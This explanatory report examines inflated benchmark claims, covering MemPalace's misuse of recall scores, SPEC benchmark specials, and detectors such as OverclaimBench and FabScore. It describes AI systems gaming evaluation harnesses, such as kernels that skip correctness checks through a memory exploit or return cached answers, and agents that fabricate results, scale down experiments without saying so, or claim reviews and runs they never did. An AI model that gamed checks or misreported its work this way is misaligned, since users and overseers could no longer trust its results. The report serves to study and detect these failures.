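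Showing the agent more tests has had mixed results as a solution. In two of the building jobs, going from no visible cases to two raised the held-out score by about 30 points, but adding two more brought no gain. In SpecBench, visible tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on a database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

Individual AgentSWE scores are rough because the main comparison includes only one attempt by each model at each job, and scores can vary greatly between attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts at the same editing job. The language model that graded the work can also make mistakes. But neither problem is likely to lower a typical score from 90 to 10 across 11 runs.

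### Exploits in the harness

A held-out set can show that software works only on particular cases, but it may not show that the software exploits the harness, because the same harness usually runs both the benchmark and the held-out tests. If Luu had run the held-out tests through a similarly altered interface, FRE would have looked better on those too.

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, ran into this problem in February 2025. It had built a system in which language models write GPU kernels to replace those in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) reported speed-ups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another, although the median over 250 tasks was 1.34 times. In its announcement, the company promised kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch for common operations.

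Outsiders could not reproduce the large speed-ups. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels, and that some turned out to be bogus because the system had cheated the evaluation. Sakana then issued a correction, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025), which said that its method "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox". The system had found a memory exploit that let it skip the correctness check in a number of cases, as well as other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, strengthened its harness and promised to revise the paper.

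Before the launch, Sakana had already discovered that some early kernels reused results from a previous PyTorch run. It threw those results out, but it had not found every exploit.

The statement does not explain the memory exploit in detail, but Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a trick of this kind in KernelBench, a public collection of GPU tasks. The harness runs the trusted PyTorch version, which leaves the correct answer in a block of memory. It then runs the new kernel, which is supposed to write its output to the same block but does nothing. The harness finds PyTorch's answer still there, accepts the kernel, and records an extremely short time.

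The revised paper by Lange, Sun and colleagues, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025), reports that their system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13x on 200 KernelBench tasks. When they excluded the tasks with known loopholes, the average fell to 1.49x. Some of the cheating kernels had passed KernelBench's checks with false speed-ups of 50x to 120x.

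A few results of that size can dominate an arithmetic mean. If the speed-up is 1.49 on 196 of 200 tasks and 84 on the other four, the mean is about 3.1. The drop from 3.13 to 1.49 comes from later runs, so it doesn't directly correct the 381-fold claim. On the stricter benchmark that Lange and colleagues built for the revised paper, the system's best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, which is a real improvement but far smaller than those in the announcement.

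Other teams have since found more tricks. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes agents that ran work on a part of the GPU that the timer did not track. Others computed the answer during the correctness check, saved it and returned the saved copy during the timed runs. To prevent this, the harness checks each kernel on several random inputs and clears one of the GPU's caches before every timed run. Saved answers also produced reported speed-ups of over 1,000 times in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), and the researchers responded by adding explicit rules to every agent's first instructions. Stanford Scaling Intelligence warns that after developers close known exploits, new ones appear that are often harder to detect.

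### Tuning by hand

Companies tuned products to benchmarks long before language models could write code. The best-known examples involve the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), whose tests customers use to compare processors. Processor makers also supply compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, so they could add optimisations that mainly helped the test programs. Luu recalls that Sun found a way to run one program in the SPECfp2000 suite, 179.art, 12 times as fast. The suite's overall score was the geometric mean of the results for 14 programs, so a twelvefold gain on one would raise it by about 19% (12^(1/14) ≈ 1.19), even if the other 13 were no faster.

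A more recent case involved Intel's compiler and 523.xalancbmk, a test program that processes XML documents. In a note on a server result from March 2023, SPEC ruled that the compiler had applied an optimisation that relied on advance knowledge of the test's code and data and had "narrow applicability". SPEC kept the result for historical reference but stopped publishing new results that used the optimisation. According to TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*, more than 2,600 results now carry this note.

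Tuning software to a large benchmark suite used to require scarce skills. To produce something like FRE by hand, a programmer would have had to understand text-matching algorithms, regex engines, compilers and the processor instructions that handle many bytes at once. Luu did it with a few minutes of typing and a month of computer time. The runs in SpecBench cost less than $20 on average. Checking the resulting claims has not become easier to the same extent, so readers have more trouble keeping up.

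An engineer who writes a special case for a SPEC program knows that it is there, but someone who leaves a coding agent running overnight may also publish the results without knowing that the agent wrote one.

### When tuning is legitimate

Code specialised for one job can really be faster at that job. Luu worked on the search index of Microsoft's Bing, where an engineer had written several compilers because each part of the system needed its own balance between compilation time and running speed. Few organisations could afford that much specialist work. Language models have made it far cheaper, so a regex engine built for one company's searches might now be worth having even if it is slower for everyone else.

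Sakana AI also has a more successful example, from the 2025 programming contest of the ICFP, a functional programming conference. Its team had written code that translated a contest problem into logical formulas for a solver. An automated loop then edited this code, using the solver's running time as the score. After 320 trials, costing about $60 in total, the program was roughly ten times as fast. Tuning to the workload was reasonable here because the program's purpose was to solve the contest problem.

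SPEC's rules for the 2026 version of its processor tests distinguish useful tuning from what SPEC calls a "benchmark special". Under these rules, an optimisation is a special if it recognises a test by its name or file path, or depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark. It is not a special if it speeds up part of at least one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%, based on the median of ten runs with the optimisation on and ten with it off. When these criteria conflict or don't settle the matter, reviewers consider how likely the optimisation is to help in ordinary programs.

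FRE's shortcut for `(?s)^(.*)$` is a borderline case. It is correct for any text, but hardly anyone needs to count the matches of a pattern that always matches once, so the shortcut would probably fail SPEC's test of practical use. The twelve-column shortcut in the CSV library is easier to defend. If a company's sales system always exports twelve columns, the shortcut saves time, provided that other tables still produce correct results. A fair claim would then be "3x faster on twelve-column tables", not "3x faster than library X".

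Saving answers in a cache can also be legitimate if the software will receive the same request repeatedly in normal use. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* therefore requires agents to report two timings for such software, one with an empty cache and one with a full cache. A README that gives only the full-cache timing doesn't show how fast the software will be for new users, whose caches start empty.

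FRE has a mode that translates a pattern into machine code before searching, which can take several seconds. This mode beats the competition on the held-out tests that reuse a pattern and leave out the translation time. If translation takes three seconds and makes each search a tenth of a second faster, the user needs 30 searches to make up the translation time. The mode therefore suits someone who runs the same pattern over thousands of files but slows down someone who searches only once.

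## How accuracy scores are inflated: the MemPalace case

Accuracy claims can mislead because a system was tuned to the test, or because "accuracy" can mean several things, some much easier to score well on than others. Both problems affected MemPalace, a free tool that stores a person's conversations with AI models so that a model can search them later. Its developers launched it on 6 April 2026, claiming 100% on two public tests of memory, LongMemEval and LoCoMo. Eight days later they removed both claims from the project's main public pages.

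### The launch

Ben Sigman, the head of a bitcoin-lending business, announced MemPalace on X and named the actress Milla Jovovich as its co-creator. Kotaku's *Resident Evil Movie Star Promotes Crypto Bro’s AI-Coded ‘MemPalace’* quotes his claims of "100% recall on LongMemEval" and of "beating every product in the space, free or paid". Sigman also claimed 100% on a second test, LoCoMo, and 92.9% on a third, ConvoMem, more than twice the score of a rival, Mem0. He said the tool needed no cloud service and no API key, the credential that lets a program call a company's model.

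Sigman wrote that he and Jovovich had spent months creating the tool with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Jovovich presented herself as one of the main architects and coders, but Kotaku quotes a user who noticed that someone had pushed the original code from an account called aya-thekeeper and then deleted the account. The project's instructions for repeating its benchmarks pointed to that account until 14 April, according to MemPalace's *History, Corrections, and Public Notices* (2026). These sources don't establish who did what, including how much of the code, benchmark scripts or documentation Claude wrote.

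Several of the critics of MemPalace's claims make rival memory tools, including Penfield and Vectorize, the maker of Hindsight. The most detailed critique is issue 29 on the project's GitHub page, filed by a user called dial481, who disclosed work on a different memory project. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory*, call dial481 an independent researcher, but Penfield keeps its audit of LoCoMo in that user's GitHub account. Readers can check most of the criticisms against MemPalace's own files.

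### Finding the right conversation and giving the right answer

MemPalace stores the exact text of conversations, rather than summaries, in ChromaDB, a widely available vector database. A small model turns each piece of text into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The database converts each question the same way and returns the stored texts whose embeddings are closest. MemPalace adds a "wing" label for each person or project and a "room" label for each topic.

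LongMemEval contains 500 questions about a user's past chats. In the version MemPalace used, each question comes with about 50 chat sessions, according to *Memory Type Varies* (2026). The system is supposed to search the sessions and write an answer, which a language model then judges. The test's main metric is the share of answers judged correct, as HackerNoon's *Resident Evil Star Milla Jovovich Shipped an AI Memory System* explains.

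MemPalace's harness stopped after the search. The creators of LongMemEval had labelled the sessions that contain the evidence for each question, and the harness checked whether any of them appeared among the first five results. This metric is called recall at 5, or more generally recall at k:

recall at k = questions with a labelled session in the first k results ÷ all questions

answer accuracy = questions with a correct final answer ÷ all questions

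Here is an invented example with four questions and k = 5.

| Question | Labelled sessions | Found in the first five | Model's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is my sister's dog called? | 1 | 1 | Biscuit | Yes |
| Where do I live now? | 2 (living in Leeds, then moving to York) | 1 (Leeds) | Leeds | No |
| How many novels have I finished this year? | 3, with one novel in each | 1 | One | No |
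| What date is my flight? | 1 | 1 | The wrong Friday | No |

The search found at least one labelled session every time, so recall at 5 is 100%, but answer accuracy is only 25%. In the second and third rows, the search missed evidence needed for the answer. In the fourth, the search found the evidence, but the model misread it.

A stricter form of recall gives credit only if every labelled session is among the first five results. In the example, this stricter recall would be 50%. Penfield points out in *Milla Jovovich just released an AI memory system* that MemPalace's harness computed both forms and that the project reported the lenient one.

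Recall is still a useful metric. If one session out of 50 contains the evidence, five sessions picked at random will include it only 10% of the time, so a high score shows that the search works. Recall also takes little compute to measure, because no model has to write or judge answers.

### Recall next to rivals' answer accuracy

The team kept detailed benchmark notes in the repository under the project's earlier name, MemPal (2026). The notes include a table that ranks memory systems on LongMemEval in a column headed "R@5" (recall at 5). MemPalace is first with 100%. Supermemory and Mastra are below it with about 99% and 94.87%, but those two figures are answer accuracy.

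This is metric substitution. Sigman's post used the word "recall", so "100% recall on LongMemEval" was a fair description of what the harness had printed. The claim to have beaten every product was unsupported, because the team had not measured the other products in the same way. Someone who knew the term "recall" might have noticed the problem, but most people would have taken a "perfect score on the standard benchmark" to mean that the tool answered every question correctly.

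The comparison with Mem0 on ConvoMem had the same fault. MemPalace's 92.9% is average recall, while Mem0's 30–45% is answer accuracy. The 92.9% also comes from only 250 of the collection's more than 75,000 questions, 50 from each of five categories.

Answer accuracy for MemPalace itself is harder to establish. Dey and Viradecha put it at about 67.2% on LongMemEval, in a table that gives no details of the run. Kotaku quotes a user on X who connected MemPalace to a language model and got the right answer 17% of the time. Such results depend heavily on the model that writes the answers, so neither number measures MemPalace alone. HackerNoon lists published answer accuracies of 71.2% to 83.0% for three other systems, which may also have used different models. A fair comparison would run every tool through the same steps with the same model.

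### Three fixes for three questions

The 100% on LongMemEval was flawed even as a recall score. According to the MemPal notes, a plain search of the stored text scored 96.6%, missing 17 of the 500 questions. The team then added rules that favour sessions containing the question's exact words, sessions from the right period, and sentences in which the user states a preference. It also had a language model, Claude Haiku, rerank the candidates by relevance. With these additions, the system scored 99.4% and missed three questions.

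The team looked at those three and wrote a fix for each:

- One question contained a phrase in quotation marks, so the team boosted sessions with the same phrase.
- One was about someone called Rachel, so the team boosted sessions that mention a name from the question.
- One was about a high school reunion. The relevant session contained the words "I still remember", so the team added that phrase and similar ones, such as "when I was in high school", to its preference rules.

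The team then reran the same 500 questions and got all 500 right. Each fix could help with other questions, since people do ask about names and quoted phrases. But the new score can't show that, because the team already knew which questions the fixes had to solve. The notes describe this as "teaching to the test."

To fix this, the team randomly split the 500 questions into 50 for tuning and 450 held-out questions, which it described as never seen during development. It reported 98.4% recall on the held-out questions. This figure replaced the 100% on the project's public pages, but it also has problems.

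The first is arithmetic. The notes give the count as 442 out of 450, which is 98.2%.

The second is that the team made the split after it had written the fixes. Unless someone deliberately put all three repaired questions among the 50, at least one is almost certainly in the "unseen" group, because a random split has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of putting all three among the 50 (50/500 × 49/499 × 48/498). The earlier rules also came from studying failures across the full set. The three repaired questions can change the result by at most 0.7 percentage points, but the influence of the earlier rules is harder to estimate.

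The third problem is that the held-out run left out the reranking step, while the 100% run included it. The team treated the 1.6-point difference between them as evidence that the fixes "are real, not overfit". But an earlier version without the three fixes had already scored the same 98.4% on all 500 questions, also without reranking. The held-out run is therefore not evidence that the fixes help or harm performance on other questions.

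### Fifty results from at most 32 sessions

LoCoMo consists of ten long conversations, each with 19 to 32 sessions, and 1,986 questions about them. For its 100% result, MemPalace let the search return up to 50 sessions, which is more than any of the conversations contains.

With that limit, the search returned the entire conversation every time, so the labelled session was always in the results. Even a search that ordered the sessions randomly would have found it. Claude Sonnet, a larger model than Haiku, then read the sessions and ranked them. If the harness counted all 50 places, the score was certain to be 100% however Sonnet ranked the sessions. If it counted only the top five or ten after the ranking, the score measured how well Sonnet reads. Neither score would measure MemPalace's search. The team acknowledged in its notes that this setting bypasses the search entirely.

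With a limit of ten sessions, plain search finds a labelled session for 60.3% of the questions. Ten sessions picked at random from an average LoCoMo conversation, which has 27.2, would already include a given one about 37% of the time. A version with extra search rules reaches 88.9% without a language model. The team worked out one of those rules on LoCoMo, after noticing that both speakers' names appear in every session and so don't help tell sessions apart. There is no held-out result for that version.

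A reader could have found this fault by comparing the limit of 50 with the length of the longest conversation. The same check works for any recall score, because a high score means little if k is close to the number of items in the collection.

### A headline score without the palace

The 96.6% score on LongMemEval has none of these faults. The team had not yet tuned anything, and the search selected five sessions out of about 50. But the run used ChromaDB's standard search on the stored text, without wings, rooms or any other feature that distinguishes MemPalace. Dey and Viradecha report that a minimal ChromaDB program gets the same result.

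Recall fell when the team switched on MemPalace's special features. It was 89.4% with rooms and 84.2% with AAAK, a system of abbreviations that shortens the stored text. Vectorize's *MemPalace Benchmarks Debunked* reports that a separate run on another machine produced the same three figures. The headline score was therefore a good score for ChromaDB, and users could learn little from it about what MemPalace adds.

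WPP's *Inside the MemPalace* reaches a similar conclusion from different data. The advertising group's research arm loaded documents from HotPotQA, a public question set, into MemPalace and into a plain vector search with the same embedding model. MemPalace found the right sentences in its top five results 83.8% of the time, and the plain search 84.8%. The gap is too small to show that the palace structure does harm, but there is no sign of a benefit either. WPP also concludes that the 96.6% "did not hold up", which goes too far because that score came from different documents and questions.

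The labels can still help someone who knows which ones to search. MemPalace originally advertised a 34% improvement from its palace structure, which came from searching only the relevant wing and room instead of everything. Vector databases have offered this kind of filter for years. The filter also has to select the right rooms. In one of the team's LoCoMo experiments, a language model chose which rooms to search, often chose the wrong ones, and recall at 5 dropped to 34.2%.

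Sigman's post also combined the perfect scores of one configuration with the privacy of another, though the two are separate in the notes. Both 100% scores required calls to a paid Claude model, which cost roughly a tenth of a cent per question with Haiku. The version that needs no API key and runs entirely on the user's machine scored 96.6% on LongMemEval and 60.3% on LoCoMo.

These are the scores after the corrections:

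| Test | Configuration | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | Plain ChromaDB search | Recall at 5 | 96.6% |
| LongMemEval | Rooms switched on | Recall at 5 | 89.4% |
| LongMemEval | AAAK abbreviations | Recall at 5 | 84.2% |
| LongMemEval, 450 questions | Extra search rules, no language model | Recall at 5 | 98.2% (reported as 98.4%) |
| LongMemEval | Estimate by Dey and Viradecha | Answer accuracy | About 67% |
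| LoCoMo | Plain ChromaDB search | Recall at 10 | 60.3% |
| LoCoMo | Extra search rules, no language model | Recall at 10 | 88.9% |

### What the team had already written down

The repository contained most of this information on launch day. Within 24 hours of the announcement, Penfield was quoting the admissions about "teaching to the test" and the limit of 50 from the team's own notes. In those notes, which ran to more than 5,000 words, the team also listed the lower LoCoMo scores and wrote that the 96.6% and the 100% on LongMemEval were different claims that belong together.

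The post on X included none of these caveats and had more than 1.5 million views by the next morning. Penfield concludes that whoever reviewed the notes knew about the problems and published the inflated numbers anyway. Another possibility is that Sigman didn't take in what the notes said, because the team had built the project with a language model, which can write thousands of words of careful methodology that nobody reads closely. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, the caveats were in a file that few readers would open.

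The table that mixes recall with answer accuracy now has a warning above it, but the warning refers to a complaint that the team dealt with on 14 April, so it was not there at launch. The sentence about scoring more than twice as high as Mem0 is still in the notes without a warning.

Two claims about features also conflicted with the repository. Sigman had described AAAK as "30x lossless compression", which would mean that a program could restore the original text exactly. Penfield found that the code cuts sentences off at 55 characters and cannot restore them. The team's own measurements also showed a 12.4-point drop in recall, which would not happen if the search could recover the full text. Sigman had also advertised a feature that catches contradictions between stored facts, but the code that stores those facts only blocked exact duplicates, so it could store both "Max loves chess" and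 "Max hates chess".

### The corrections

Jovovich and Sigman responded the day after the launch in a note kept in MemPalace's log. They agreed that AAAK loses information and that the 34% improvement was misleading. They also withdrew an example meant to show how much space AAAK saves. They had estimated its length in tokens (the word fragments that language models read) by dividing the number of characters by three. When they counted the tokens, the English text had 66 and the "compressed" version had 73. They explained that the contradiction checker existed as a separate program, but nobody had connected it to the rest of the tool.

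The team did not yet give up its 100% score on LongMemEval, which it called "real" because it had the result files. The objection was to how the team had reached the score and what it had compared the score with, not to the files.

According to memtrust, a project that runs its own tests of memory tools, on 12 April the maintainers closed two proposals to correct the benchmark reporting, one within seven minutes, and merged neither. Two days later the team rewrote the benchmark pages. It removed the 100% scores and the tables comparing MemPalace with other products, and thanked dial481 for the audit. It also admitted that figures of about 85% for Mem0 and for Zep, another rival, had no published source.

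The revised README leads with 96.6% and labels it recall. MemPalace explains there that it no longer compares itself with other tools because placing recall next to answer accuracy "is not an honest comparison". This is a more thorough correction than most projects make, and Dey and Viradecha praise it.

Some errors remained after the corrections. The README describes the version that scored 98.4% as tuned on the 50 questions set aside for tuning, but the team had written the fixes before setting those questions aside. The correction log links the 98.4% to reranking, which that run did not use. An older documentation page, MemPalace's *Benchmarks*, still shows the mixed table with MemPalace at 100% and Mem0 at the unsourced 85%.

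Dey and Viradecha's academic analysis of the case repeats the mistake. They describe how MemPalace mixed the two metrics, but their own comparison table lists Mastra's 94.9%, which is answer accuracy, in a column for recall at 5. They also state that the table uses recall throughout.

### What the replications confirmed

In its defence, the project says that its basic result is real and that anyone can repeat it, and the evidence supports this. A user called gizmax reproduced the 96.6% on an Apple computer in under five minutes, and the project obtained it again on a Linux machine on 14 April. The scripts, data and per-question results are public, which is more than many projects offer.

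The team also repeated the reranked run with minimax-m2.7, a model from a different company, and got 99.2% recall at 5, or four misses in 500 questions. The high score therefore doesn't depend on Claude, although this run didn't reproduce the perfect score.

But such a replication can only confirm that the script produces the number. Someone who reran the original 100% configuration would also have got about 100%, because the three fixes were in the code and the harness still measured recall. Finding those faults required reading the harness and the history of the changes.

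Many memory tools have a language model extract facts from each conversation and discard the rest. Citing the 96.6%, the team argues that keeping the full text works better because nothing gets lost. Penfield, despite its criticism, agrees that the result is interesting and suggests that such tools make extraction too complicated. Dey and Viradecha call keeping the full text the project's most important insight. The reasoning is plausible, since nobody knows in advance which details a later question will need. The numbers are weaker evidence, because they again compare MemPalace's recall with the answer accuracy of tools that extract facts. Mem0 has since announced a new method that still extracts facts, with a reported score of 93.4% on LongMemEval, up from about 49%.

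### Errors in LoCoMo's answer key

The LoCoMo claim drew attention to a separate problem, mistakes in the test itself. Penfield Labs (2026), in *We audited LoCoMo*, checked the answer key for the 1,540 questions that most published evaluations use and found 99 errors that could affect scores, or 6.4% of the key. The other 446 questions in the test are trick questions that a system should decline to answer.

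In one case, the answer key requires "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker mentions only "this beauty", and the caption of the attached picture describes a red sports car. The car's model appears only in the search terms used to find the picture, and memory tools never receive those terms. In another case, a speaker refers on a Thursday to "last Saturday", and the key gives the date of the Sunday. For 24 questions, the key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker.

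The answer key's errors limit answer accuracy, so a system that answered every LoCoMo question correctly would disagree with the key 99 times and score about 93.6%. MemPalace's harness never compared an answer with the key. It checked whether the search had returned a labelled session, and because every session was returned, 100% was guaranteed. Penfield's argument that the key's errors made this score mathematically impossible is therefore another case of confusing the two metrics.

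93.6% is not a strict limit, because the judge also makes mistakes. Published evaluations commonly have a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, compare each answer with the key. Penfield Labs wrote a deliberately wrong answer for each of the 1,540 questions and gave the answers to this judge with the instructions published evaluations use. It caught about 89% of answers that contained a specific error, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted 62.81% of vague answers that named the right topic without any of the details.

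How much the judge's errors inflate a score depends on how the system fails. Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. If its other 30 answers are all vague, the judge accepts about 19 of them and the system scores 89%. If they all contain specific errors, the judge accepts about three and the system scores 73%. A tool that finds roughly the right conversation but misses the details could therefore outscore one that is right more often.

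Real systems also fail in ways that Penfield Labs did not test, so the 62.81% does not measure how far a particular published score is inflated. The test used only wrong answers, so it could not measure how often the judge rejects correct ones.

The audit comes from a company with a product to sell, but the company published all 99 errors and the scripts it used to test the judge, so others can check them. The audit's conclusion that small differences between LoCoMo scores mean little also applies to the company's own product. Differences in set-up can affect scores even more than errors in the answer key. Penfield describes a dispute in which Zep reported a LoCoMo score of 84% for its tool, and Mem0's chief technology officer put it at 58.44% after changing the evaluation.

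## Numbers no run produced, and numbers taken from the wrong run

The disputed MemPalace scores came from real runs, but other benchmark claims contain a number that no run produced (fabrication) or one that belongs to a different run, metric or experiment (misattribution). In a README, both look like correct results, so a reader can detect them only by looking for the run.

### How a missing result becomes a number

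A language model writes a report by continuing the text in its context, which may include the user's request, a plan, some scripts and the output of commands it has run. If the context includes the benchmark harness's output, the model can copy the number from it. If not, the report still needs a number, and the model can make up a plausible one.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to time a new CSV library against library X and add the result to the README, but library X won't install. The agent could report the problem, or it could write a stand-in for X that only waits 4.5 seconds, to check that the rest of the script works. If the stand-in stays in, the script runs without errors and prints a speed-up of 3. Or the agent may skip the run and base the README on the line in the user's plan that the new library "should be about 3x faster".

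In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ten machine-learning research projects that required experiments. In eight of them, the reported results were based on synthetic or placeholder data. A language model that could read the code and logs identified these cases, and human reviewers caught some from the finished papers alone. One reviewer noticed a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should score about 0.5. According to its records, the agent often made up data after a crash or a missing dependency, even when explicitly instructed not to fabricate results.

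Ten projects is a small sample, and the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Newer evidence suggests that stronger models rarely invent a whole computation. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models on 436 atmospheric science problems and searched the responses for descriptions of computations that never took place. They confirmed ten cases, eight from two versions of ClimateGPT, a specialised model, and two from Qwen-3.6-27B, a fairly small general one. The search relied on the wording of the responses, so it may have missed some.

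The strongest models made a different mistake. One problem about air pollution required a particular set of coefficients for how a plume spreads. GPT-5.5 used another set but stated that it had used the required one. A README has the same fault if it lists a time measured with version 2.1 of library X as the result for version 2.4.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a similar case from its own preparation, which involved help from Anthropic's Fable 5. The model presented accurate tables from the experiment's result files but misdescribed one script's purpose and wrongly said the study lacked a certain test. When the author challenged it, the model replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This is a single incident and the record is not public, but it is a reason to check the sentences around a table separately from the numbers in it.

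Agents may also replace a full run with one that uses less compute. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 30 attempts by their own agent system to reproduce published machine-learning experiments. They report that 93% of the runs executed robustly, but only 13 of the 30 were free of shortcuts. Sixteen stopped before completing the experiment. In six, including some that stopped early, the agent scaled down the experiment without reporting it, for example by training for fewer steps.

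In one of these attempts, a text-generating component would not compile. The agent replaced it with a lookup of exactly matching strings and got the expected metrics without training anything. A benchmark of the CSV library could go wrong in the same way if the agent ran short of time, tested a 5-megabyte table and reported the result as the speed-up for the 500-megabyte one.

### A benchmark reported complete without an API call

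In *My AI Agent Told Me the Benchmark Was Complete* (April 2026), the developer Gajvoronski describes progress reports on a run that had not started. The account is an anecdote about one person's evening and comes without the logs. Gajvoronski wanted to know whether GLM-5.1, a relatively cheap model, could replace Claude Opus 4.6 in a product. A coding agent was supposed to send the same tasks to three models, including these two, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. A scoring agent that itself ran on Opus 4.6 would then grade the answers.

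The agent reported that two tasks were complete and scored, and that a third was in progress. It gave response times for the third task, two minutes for GLM-5.1 and 16 seconds for Opus. But no request had reached OpenRouter, because the session had no API key loaded. There was no log file, and the account balance had not changed. Gajvoronski noticed only when the final report was empty.

The agent had lost the key when the software compacted the session, replacing the earlier part of the conversation with a summary. Gajvoronski thinks the agent still had the harness code and the task definitions, and that it described what such a run would normally look like.

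The developer then loaded the key and started a real run, which also recorded a missing result as a number. The input file for a bug-fixing task contained a syntax error, so none of the three models could complete the task, and the harness gave each a 0 out of 10. The averages, 5.25 for GLM-5.1 and 4.98 for Opus, included these zeros. The money ran out before the last task. The agent still marked GLM-5.1 as "adopted" in the file the product uses to choose a model, and Gajvoronski had to change it back.

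Gajvoronski first gives the cost as $6.08, slightly more than the whole account balance, and later revises it to between $12 and $18 without explaining how the account covered the difference. The main claim is easier to accept because the log directory, the account balance and the final report all support it.

Afterwards, Gajvoronski adopted the rule "No artifact, no claim." Every progress report now has to cite a line in a log, a file with its hash (a short code computed from the file's contents) or the identification number that OpenRouter attaches to each response. The identification number is probably the best evidence, because an agent can write a log file itself but can't easily add a charge to OpenRouter's records.

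### OverclaimBench

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents claim work they haven't done. Their test, OverclaimBench, which appeared in September 2026, consists of five file reviews, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. The files in each review fit into every model's context, and the researchers did not break any tools or withhold files. The prompt asked the agent to state how it had scoped its review.

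Twelve models did each of the five reviews 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers leniently counted a file as opened if even one line found only in that file appeared in the output of the agent's tools. A language model then compared each agent's final response with the list of files that agent had not opened.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
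|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| Incomplete, and the agent disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Incomplete, and the agent did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Incomplete, but the agent claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

In total, 67.9% of the runs were incomplete, and 80.4% of those ended with a misleading response, meaning one that contained a false claim or failed to mention the gap. The share of incomplete runs that ended this way ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The type of misleading response also varied by model. Of Grok-4.6's incomplete runs, only 9.8% ended with a false claim, while 65.9% ended with no mention of the gap.

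Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. In a separate experiment with six of the models, requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to helper agents led them to open more files, but did not make their reports more honest when the review was still incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward a response that looks complete even if the work isn't, although they did not test this. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for why an older model, o3, made false claims about its own actions. OpenAI later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading responses in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

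OverclaimBench tests file review, and no agent in it had to measure anything. It also used large, demanding collections of files, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. Its percentages therefore don't estimate how often agents invent speed-ups. The AgentSWE study described earlier, whose tasks were closer to ordinary software work, found false claims of success in nine of 61 closing reports.

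But an agent that runs 25 of the 40 workloads in a benchmark suite is much like one that opens 25 of 40 files. Its claim to have run the whole suite is weak evidence, so a reader should look for 40 results in the log.

### How FabScore checks each number

FabScore uses a coding agent to compare the numbers in AI-written research papers with the papers' code. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, describe four stages:

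1. The agent lists the paper's results. It takes every number from the tables together with its row and column headings, then the figures, then any numbers in the results text that are not already in a table. It leaves out settings such as the number of training rounds.
2. It reads the code and any stored logs. Sometimes this is enough to confirm or contradict a result.
3. If reading doesn't settle the question and the code looks usable, it runs the relevant experiment.
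4. It gives each result one of six verdicts.

The researchers applied FabScore to 144 papers that came with code and obtained 6,978 verdicts. Most of the papers came from three automated research systems, and 54 were submissions to a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, the logs or a new run support the result | 50.0% |
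| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the data in the paper | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the one in the paper | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The number conflicts with the logs or with a new run | 3.0% |
| No code files | There is no relevant code or output | 28.8% together with the next row |
| Insufficient evidence | There is some relevant material, but not enough to decide | |

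A result with several faults gets the verdict for the earliest one, so wrong data takes precedence over a wrong procedure.

The three kinds of fabrication add up to 21.2% of the results. Some fabricated results are placeholders that stayed in a script. One conference submission reported that its method detected anomalies 15–30% better than existing ones on real datasets. The repository contained no such comparison, only four hard-coded scores and a comment that the script was creating synthetic data "for demonstration". Another submission reported a success rate of 85.5%, with a margin of 4.5 points. Its script added random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85, so its log would vary slightly from run to run, as a real log would.

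FabScore uses "fabrication" to cover more than numbers no run produced. It also includes results from a formula that computes the wrong quantity and correct numbers taken from a different model's run (misattribution). For about 520 results, roughly a third of all fabrication verdicts, the code used simulated or typed-in values in place of part of the experiment. These are the closest to invented numbers. Of the 206 results in the "result fabrication" category, 86% conflicted with the project's own stored logs or output files, so a reader could have found the conflict without running anything. A language model sorted the results into these groups, so the counts are approximate.

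Six human experts checked the 144 suspected fabrications that FabScore flagged in 30 of the papers. Two experts examined each one and agreed on a verdict. They confirmed 142, a precision of 98.6%, and agreed with FabScore's classification of the type of fabrication in 83.8% of the confirmed cases. They did not search for fabrications that FabScore had missed.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues tried two coding agents on the same 30 papers. Claude Code, which they chose for the full study, flagged the 144 suspected fabrications. OpenAI's Codex flagged 337, of which the experts confirmed 270. If both agents checked the same list of results, Claude Code missed at least 128 confirmed fabrications, nearly half of those Codex found. The 21.2% is therefore probably too low for these papers.

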